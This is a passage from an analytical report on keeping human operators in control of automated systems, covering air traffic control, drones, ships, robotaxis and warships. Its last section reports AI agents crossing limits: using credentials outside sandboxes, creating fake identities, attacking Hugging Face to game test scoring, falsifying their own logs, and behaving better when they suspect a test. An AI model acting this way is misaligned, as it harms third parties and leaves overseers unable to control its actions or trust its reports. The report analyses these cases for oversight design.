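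### Keeping the operator ready, or doing without

One response to the ironies of automation is to keep the operator doing part of the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, in which people recovered faster with less automation, supports the general idea. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, however, and the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

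Operators who share the work with a system can keep their skills without staying aware of everything the system does. In Delft's experiment, controllers who handled some flights themselves paid less attention to the system's flights.

A more flexible version returns work to the operator when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator with two settings. In the highly automated one, the system resolves predicted short-term conflicts by itself. If the controller's vigilance falls, it switches to a setting in which the controller has to act on conflicts predicted within 60 seconds. It also highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 11 seconds at 480 knots) since the controller last looked at it. The extra work should make a bored controller more alert,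 but it could be risky if the controller is exhausted.

Operators can also be trained to handle failures. Schmutz and colleagues cite a study in which coordination training helped mixed teams under degraded conditions, especially teams that had been doing badly. The 15 drivers' falling collision rate also suggests that people can learn from practice emergencies. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Training also has to continue throughout an operator's career, because skills fade.

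The last option is to remove the duty to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the harm would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Auto GCAS has the best record of this approach, since it has saved unconscious pilots. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the driver of a simulated car may be asleep in a reclined seat. The car gives 30 seconds' warning and then stops by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

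Aircraft can't stop in the air, so an air traffic system would need another way to keep them safe while a controller catches up. Mallard's communications check already tests whether aircraft would stay separated for 15 minutes on their last instructions. If they did in real traffic, a controller would have those 15 minutes to understand the situation, about as long as the quickest of Bainbridge's manual operators took before a shift.

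## Do the principles carry over to other sectors?

Methods from air traffic control rely on conditions that other sectors may lack, such as time. An air traffic controller might have 15 minutes, but someone advising a robotaxi that has stopped at a junction has less because the car starts to block traffic at once.

### What air traffic control takes for granted

Six of these conditions matter most:

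- The traffic cooperates. Pilots follow their clearances, so software such as Mallard can predict where each aircraft will be.
- Procedures are in writing. A designer can turn a 5-mile separation rule into a check for a run-time monitor.
- Jurisdictions are clear. The automation steering SAS123 can tell where the neighbour's airspace begins and whose permission it needs.
- Operators hold licences. Whoever answers a request is competent to judge it.
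- There are usually minutes of warning. The Reduced Autonomy Workspace uses them to wait for a good moment to ask.
- There is a safe default. If the controller doesn't answer, SAS123 turns left.

The table gives a rough comparison of the sectors on three of these conditions.

| Sector | Does other traffic cooperate? | Usual time for a person to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Yes | Minutes | The aircraft takes a route that breaks no rule |
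| City drones | Mostly | Seconds, once they are flying | The drone hovers or lands |
| Ships | Mostly, apart from small boats | Minutes | The ship slows down or holds its position, if it has room |
| Trains | Yes | Minutes | The train waits at a signal |
| Road vehicles | Often not | Seconds | The car stops, possibly in the way |
| Military aircraft | Not the enemy's | Seconds to minutes | The aircraft circles or flies home, if it can |

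### Drones over a city

Air traffic controllers instruct aircraft one at a time, which limits each controller to about 7–15 aircraft at once in a sector, according to *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021). A city could have hundreds of drones, close enough together for many conflicts to develop in a short time. Having the drones ask an operator about each conflict would not work either. An operator who needs two minutes per request can answer 30 an hour, so 300 drones each asking once every ten hours would take up all of the operator's time.

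Their design gives the controller power over groups of drones instead. They developed it in two small workshops, mostly with people from air traffic control, and tried it in a simulator. In the main scenario, two delivery services with crossing routes are about to start flying. The controller draws a no-fly zone around each service's base to keep crossing traffic out, then separates the two services by altitude where their routes meet. The services replan their flights to fit these restrictions.

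On the six levels of cognitive control, the design divides the work roughly like this.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 6 Framing | People, although the system's design limits which ideas they can act on |
| 5 Effects | Regulators, local government and drone companies set the goals |
| 4 Values | The controller sets limits on risk, congestion and noise, within the regulations |
| 3 Generic | The controller chooses zones and layers |
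| 2 Implementation | The controller adjusts the zones to the place, and the drone services plan flights around them |
| 1 Physical | The drones steer and avoid one another |

The controller works mainly at levels 2 and 3, because regulations already settle much of what happens at the higher levels. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius deliberately left steering to the drones, because a controller who could steer every drone would have no time to plan ahead or reconsider what kind of situation they were facing.

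In an earlier version of the scenario, the controller dealt with the conflict after take-off. The researchers moved the decision to before take-off and let the controller fast-forward a simulation to see where conflicts would occur. One run took 3 minutes and 23 seconds, which is reasonable for planning but would probably be too slow with drones already in the air. Deciding earlier can therefore give a drone controller minutes of warning that wouldn't be available during flight.

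Planning ahead helps less with surprises. In the second workshop, the participants discussed what would happen if an ambulance helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital, a problem like the one the blood drone had at the playing field. They suggested a no-fly zone that moves with the helicopter, a temporary fixed zone, or a reserved tube of airspace. But the controller can't create a tube if the software has no way to represent one, even when one is clearly needed. The participants concluded that the system would have to act by itself if the controller had no time to react. Nobody had settled which traffic should then have priority.

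Written limits carry over well to drones, but requests about single aircraft do not. This conclusion comes from workshops and a moderately realistic simulator. The researchers had not tested the design in the field.

### Ships and trains

Some other control rooms resemble air traffic control more closely. A vessel traffic service monitors ships in a busy port or strait from the shore, and train controllers decide which train may use a stretch of track and when. According to Linköping University, Nylin's research includes cooperation with both because their working environments and problems are similar to those in air traffic control. That similarity is a good reason to try the methods there, but this is a research plan and doesn't yet show that they work in those sectors.

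Some of the necessary changes are easy to foresee. A train can't steer around a conflict, so the automation would usually hold it at a signal by default. The automation might request permission to send a freight train ahead of a late express, and the request would still need a deadline, a default and an estimate of the benefit. On the water, each ship's master stays in command, and a vessel traffic service mostly gives information and advice. Automation on shore would therefore often have to persuade the master to turn, whereas air traffic automation could instruct an aircraft to do so.

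Autonomous ships have recently acquired rules about who is in charge. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, goes through its provisions on remote operators:

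- A human master should always be responsible for the ship and able to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, unless there are people on board.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.
- An incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship.
- The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.
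- The ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what people and software did.

The terms for changing masters resemble an air traffic handoff, and the independent override follows the same reasoning as a run-time monitor. Neves da Luz warns that a capability gap could still arise, in which a master is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. For example, international law requires a master to help people in danger at sea, but a master on land can do this only if the designers have given the uncrewed ship a way to rescue people.

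A centre may also serve several ships. Under the code, staff should be able to organise and delegate alerts by ship. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), from the classification society DNV, notes that the centre needs certification from the flag state of every ship it operates. Organising alerts by ship helps when one ship is in trouble, but it doesn't provide more staff if a storm or a failed satellite link affects all of them at once.

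IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. It plans to gather experience with the voluntary code first, but DNV reports that IMO could adopt the mandatory version before this phase is complete.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A car in a city may have only seconds to react, so a person far away can't reliably steer it round a child who runs into the road. In remote assistance, that person instead answers questions sent by the vehicle, such as whether it may cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed, while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" team that answers such questions for the robotaxi company Waymo.

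If an autonomous vehicle can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping where it causes as little danger as possible. Manufacturers in California must describe how their vehicles do this, and how the vehicles would come to a controlled stop if the system failed too badly to reach that condition, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

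On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

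Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, in a filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, and Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city transport agency's account of how the day developed.

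| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights have failed, and Waymo's vehicles are coping |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo vehicle delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
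| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for stuck vehicles 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026).

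The accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its vehicles, while the city documented at least four. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this looks like Waymo's count of stops, and some vehicles must have stopped more than once. The city also acknowledges that it can't easily separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut.

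### Requests that arrive together

In normal traffic, cars' requests for help are largely unrelated to one another. Suppose each of 800 cars requests help once every 200 minutes, and each of ten assistants takes half a minute per answer. The cars send 4 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 20, so no car waits long.

When the power fails, each moving car meets a dark signal every 10 minutes and asks for help at half of them, so it sends one request every 20 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The backlog therefore grows until half the fleet has stopped to wait. The other 400 cars then send 20 requests a minute, and each stopped car waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

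| Response to the power cut | Cars waiting at any time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change | About 400 | 20 minutes |
| Five more assistants | About 200 | 7 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark signal in ten | Very few | Under a minute |

Hiring 50% more assistants still leaves a quarter of the fleet stationary. Having the cars ask fewer questions works much better, provided they can cross safely without asking.

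Normal operation gives little warning of this, because the number of independent requests varies less, relative to its average, as a fleet grows. If a fleet averages 4 requests a minute, the number typically varies by about 2, or half the average. In a fleet 25 times as large, the average is 100 and the number typically varies by about 10, or a tenth of the average. A growing company can therefore employ fewer assistants per car and still answer quickly, until something affects all the cars at once.

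SAS123 avoids this problem because it turns left if the controller is too busy to answer. Waymo's vehicles were designed to wait until someone answered, and a stopped car that is safe by itself may not be safe when many others have stopped too. As the safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". A commentary from Stanford CIS, which studies law and technology, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

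### What has changed since the power cut

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so vehicles there send fewer requests. At the city hearing, it reported more training for hotline staff and a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how many remote operators it has per vehicle, so outsiders can't do the calculation above with real numbers.

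California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes several that bear on the events in San Francisco:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area by electronic message. Companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave, and no others may enter.
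- Remote assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training.

These rules supply some of what air traffic control already had, including licensed operators and boundaries that someone has the authority to set.

Companies must also report vehicles that get stuck, and whether several got stuck at the same time. But a vehicle counts as stuck only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Nearly all the long stops in San Francisco ended without either, so most of a similar backlog wouldn't appear in the new reports. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but the city can't see the details because Waymo claims they are confidential.

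Regulators approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). But in October they introduced a rule to penalise companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

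On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and that another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had led to restrictions and corrective measures in May, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Waymo had only begun to restore its freeway service in late July. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

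During the power cut, cars waited for permission at junctions that many of them could probably have crossed safely. Cars on the freeway drove on without permission. Road crews can move a closure overnight and mark it with cones, so a car has to recognise the closure from what it sees. An electronic message from an emergency official solves this problem only for the areas it covers.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. Nusca cites company figures showing that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. A vehicle can evidently avoid collisions well and still be poor at recognising a particular kind of limit.

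### Warships and uncrewed military aircraft

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, examine what happens when a method used for cars is applied to warships. They start from the car industry's six-level scale of automation. At level 3, the car drives but a person has to watch it and be ready to take over. At level 4, the car drives itself in certain areas and arranges a handover before it leaves them. Frizell and Weir reject level 3 for long drives but consider level 4 workable, because the car can pull over if the driver isn't ready.

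On a warship, battle damage can force a handover without notice, leaving the crew to do a task they rarely practise in a situation too complex for the automation. Frizell and Weir therefore advise designers to avoid both levels if they can. They also show how a navy can create level 3 by accident if it automates two people's jobs to save on crew and assigns one person to monitor both machines.

Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones raise similar problems. The US Air Force is developing jets for this purpose, including the YFQ-42. A fighter pilot directing one has little attention to spare, and an enemy may jam the radio link between them. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets the outer limits on what people can delegate to an armed uncrewed aircraft. It doesn't list which decisions a pilot may hand over, so those decisions depend on the weapon, the mission and the orders in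 force.

Playbook-style delegation suits these aircraft better than frequent requests do, because the pilot can set a goal and a list of things to avoid before the link fails, and the aircraft can keep to them afterwards.

### What would count as proof

Most claims that these methods work across sectors are based on case analysis. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius worked through a scenario, and Frizell and Weir drew conclusions about ships from cars. This kind of work can reveal a missing condition, such as time for a handover, but it can't show that operators would do better with a method than without it.

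A stronger test would give trained operators in two sectors the same kind of request, with a deadline, a default and an estimate of the benefit. Researchers would compare this method with each sector's current practice, measuring how quickly and how well people answered, how much their other work suffered, and how often the system crossed a limit. They should also predict where the method will fail. If it depends on a safe default, it should do well with trains waiting at signals and badly with cars stopped at junctions. Confirming both predictions would be more convincing than two successes, because it would show that the researchers understood why the method works.

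The test also has to include difficult conditions. For autonomous ships, Neves da Luz suggests testing transfers of command between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine voyages. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. Fleet size matters because a trial with a few dozen cars and a few junctions without working traffic lights would probably have found nothing wrong. According to Waymo, its confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts.

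## Do general-purpose AI agents keep to the limits people set?

Drones, ships and robotaxis each have one kind of job, so their designers can anticipate much of what might go wrong. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model with software tools that let it run programs, change files and send messages. The same agent might repair a website and then book flights, and its makers will not have foreseen either task in detail.

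Suppose a hotel asks an agent to speed up its booking page "without touching the live site", and gives it a test copy to work on. The agent finds that thousands of old records are slowing the page down and deletes them from the test copy. But the test copy and the live site share a database, so the hotel loses records it needs.

The blood drone's closed zone was defined by coordinates, but the hotel's limit is a phrase that the agent has to interpret. Changing the live site's code clearly counts as touching it, and restarting a server that runs both copies of the site might count too. The hotel can enforce part of the limit through access permissions, by withholding the live site's password. The rest depends on how well the agent infers what the hotel wants, which language models do unevenly.

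### Old questions in a new setting

In their November 2026 report for the multi-agent research community, Mirsky and colleagues observe that people usually specify the result they want from an agent much more clearly than what it may do to get it. The hotel, for example, described the problem but didn't say whether the agent could delete anything. The agent therefore has to decide when to act, ask, wait, refuse or return control. Researchers developed transfer-of-control strategies for such decisions in office assistants more than twenty years ago.

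Dividing a task among several agents makes this harder. Connecting the agents doesn't settle which one is responsible for which part, or what the others should do if one can't finish. Mirsky and colleagues want the software to record responsibilities and unfinished commitments, so that it changes the plan after a failure instead of just trying again.

They also think recent security incidents happened partly because language-model researchers failed to learn from older work on agents. That seems fair for requests and handovers, but the older work is less helpful when nobody can write the limit down.

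### Allowed, ask first and forbidden

Programming agents typically sort actions into three groups: those they may take freely, those that need approval and those they may not take at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission settings in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users can also confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, or turn the approval prompts off.

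| Setting | What happens to a risky action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The user approves or refuses it | People stop reading the requests |
| Sandbox | The sandbox blocks it | Someone has to configure each new capability |
| No prompts | It goes ahead | Nothing catches a mistake |
| Auto mode | Software checks it in place of the user | The check misses some dangerous actions |

Approval works only if the person can tell what an action will do. The hotel's manager might sensibly approve a request to delete old records from the test copy, because nothing in the request reveals the shared database.

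Frequent requests also lead to what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, the habit of approving without paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%, which either careful or careless users could produce. Suppose 5 requests in every 100 are harmful. A careful user who refuses those 5 and 2 others approves 93%. So does a user who refuses 7 at random, but that user stops only 7% of harmful actions on average.

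The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe and prefers auto mode, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent that follows these instructions is taking orders from someone with no authority over it, and the user may never see them.

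### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, it measured turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
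| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but people who use the product 750 times in a few months may have worked differently from the start. Someone who approves every action also has less reason to interrupt, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't show how closely they watch or how many mistakes they miss.

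The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice of approaches; in 12%, it requested missing credentials or access; and in 11%, it wanted approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

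The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% of their actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions sampled. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where an agent has more chances to make mistakes. Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data.

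### Agents that crossed limits

An agent that lacks a password can ask for it or use one it finds. Anthropic tests this choice by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the limit |
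|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The weakened sandbox gives models an opportunity that they would rarely have in ordinary work, so these are not everyday failure rates.

Mythos 5 also crossed limits outside the sandbox tests. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a public site for sharing software, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. In its own assessment, Anthropic had found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressions. If Anthropic's analysis is right, Mythos 5 had detected the limit, unlike a drone with a positioning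 error, so better detection would not have stopped it.

The largest known incident, also in July, involved OpenAI's agents. During a test of hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

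The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned task. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Miller's rules for delegation require an agent to report when it can't achieve its goal, but a test that rewards only success gives it no reason to do so. The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and some attempts succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. An operator who relies on an agent's log to check whether it stayed within its limits therefore needs a copy that the agent can't alter.

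OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so the attack is weak evidence about how often released products behave this way.

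Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that every important redaction was mentioned. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that the scope was too narrow and that OpenAI had too much control for the work to count as independent. These limitations matter more for the account of the agents' motives than for the fact that hundreds of agents took part.

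Other companies' agents have crossed similar limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

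### Is the problem shrinking?

Training seems to be fixing the problem, since the rate in the sandbox tests fell from 39% to about 3% within months. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 took risky actions on its own initiative less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

Progress has been less even on other limits. A model can stay inside a sandbox and still help a user do something it should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

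More troublingly, models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Mythos 5.2 did so more often than other recent Claude models, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Models don't always voice their suspicions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the chance that these suspicions are more common than the company believes.

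If Mythos 5.2 never crossed a limit when it suspected a test, its crossing rate in the remaining scenarios would be higher than the overall 3.1%. It would be 3.1% divided by those scenarios' share of the total.

| Scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Crossing rate in the others |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |

This is the worst case because it assumes that suspicion always prevents a crossing. It is also hard to tell which row applies, because some suspicions go unvoiced and counting only the voiced ones would understate the share.

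There are reasons to doubt the worst case. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also showed significant awareness of being tested, yet it crossed the limit in 39% of scenarios. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would grade them, and their attempt to deceive it led them to attack. Suspecting a test could even make a model less careful, if it concludes that the computers it is attacking are part of the exercise. The tests would then overstate the problem.

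The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size in ordinary use is unknown. Although test results improved, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" when it released Mythos 5.1, because the recent incidents had made it less certain. Records of real work would be better evidence than more staged tests, if someone monitors the work closely enough to notice when an agent crosses a limit.

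### Which methods fit software agents

Limits that software enforces from outside fit these agents well. Like a run-time monitor, a sandbox works even when the agent recognises a limit and ignores it. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training after its incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows that such limits have to cover groups as well as single agents, since the agents did things together that they could not have done alone.

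Working agreements also carry over. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting users restrict an agent's resources, tools and scope without specifying every action, as planners already do for drones. The hotel's agreement might look like this:

- The agent may read and change the code of the test copy, and reports its changes afterwards.
- It asks before deleting more than 100 records. If nobody answers within an hour, it leaves them alone.
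- Separate software blocks any connection to the live site's database.

The last term would have stopped the agent when it first tried to open the test copy's records, and revealed that both copies used the same database. The second term works because fixing a slow booking page can usually wait an hour. Waiting is a safe default for many software tasks, but not for a robotaxi at a busy junction.

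Methods that depend on a measurable margin carry over less well. A control barrier function slows a vehicle as it approaches a boundary, but an agent can work harmlessly for hours and then delete the hotel's bookings with one command. Software can gradually limit spending, the number of deleted records and the amount of data sent elsewhere, because these are all measurable. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an agent is to misunderstanding an instruction such as "without touching the live site".

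Conformal prediction has a similar difficulty because it needs past cases that resemble the next one. A company whose agent processes the same kind of invoice every day could collect such cases, but someone who gives an agent a new kind of task each time could not.

A Simplex backup needs a safe state to return to. A saved copy can provide one for files, but an email to a customer can't be unsent, so it makes sense to require approval mainly for irreversible actions. At the rate Anthropic measured, a user would see about 8 approval requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. The software would still have to identify which actions are irreversible, and the hotel's deletion would have looked like a harmless change to a test copy.

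NATS instructors grade trainee controllers by looking for unsafe steps as well as bad results. Grading agents the same way would catch some mistakes that happened to do no harm, but it is hard to do at scale. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study roughly a week of activity, and people could still read only a small part of it themselves.
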